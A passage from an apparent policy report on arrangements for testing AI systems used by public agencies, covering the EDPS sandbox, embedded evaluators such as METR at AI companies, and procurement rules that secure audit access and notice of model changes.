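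In October 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor opened a smaller scheme, a pilot "sandbox" in which EU institutions can test AI systems under its guidance before launch. It reports overwhelming interest, but participation is voluntary, so careless institutions are the least likely to join. The Supervisor will also police some of the systems it has advised on. It has put its AI Act work in a separate unit from its data protection staff, but this does not separate the staff who advise on the AI Act from those who enforce it.

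Placing evaluators inside AI companies gives them the closest access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, would have access similar to that of employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Embedded evaluators could learn about an upcoming change to a model long before an agency noticed the change in its letters.

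The evaluators' work helps a legality watchdog mostly indirectly. The evaluators mainly study the safety of the models and the companies, and they have no reason to know Dutch or Portuguese housing law. Their access also depends on agreements with the companies they examine. A watchdog could read what they publish about a model's reliability, but it could not send them to find out why applicants with poor Portuguese get more refusals.

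Whoever tests the agent at work therefore has to do so at the agency. A small technical staff with money to hire evaluators seems the most practical arrangement, and a shared team would be worth adding once many agencies use the same few models. All of these testers need the supplier's cooperation, which is easiest to get before the agency signs the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. The housing agency alone has little bargaining power over a large cloud company, but a central body that buys for the whole government could insist on test access, notice of changes and a guaranteed period in which the old version stays available.
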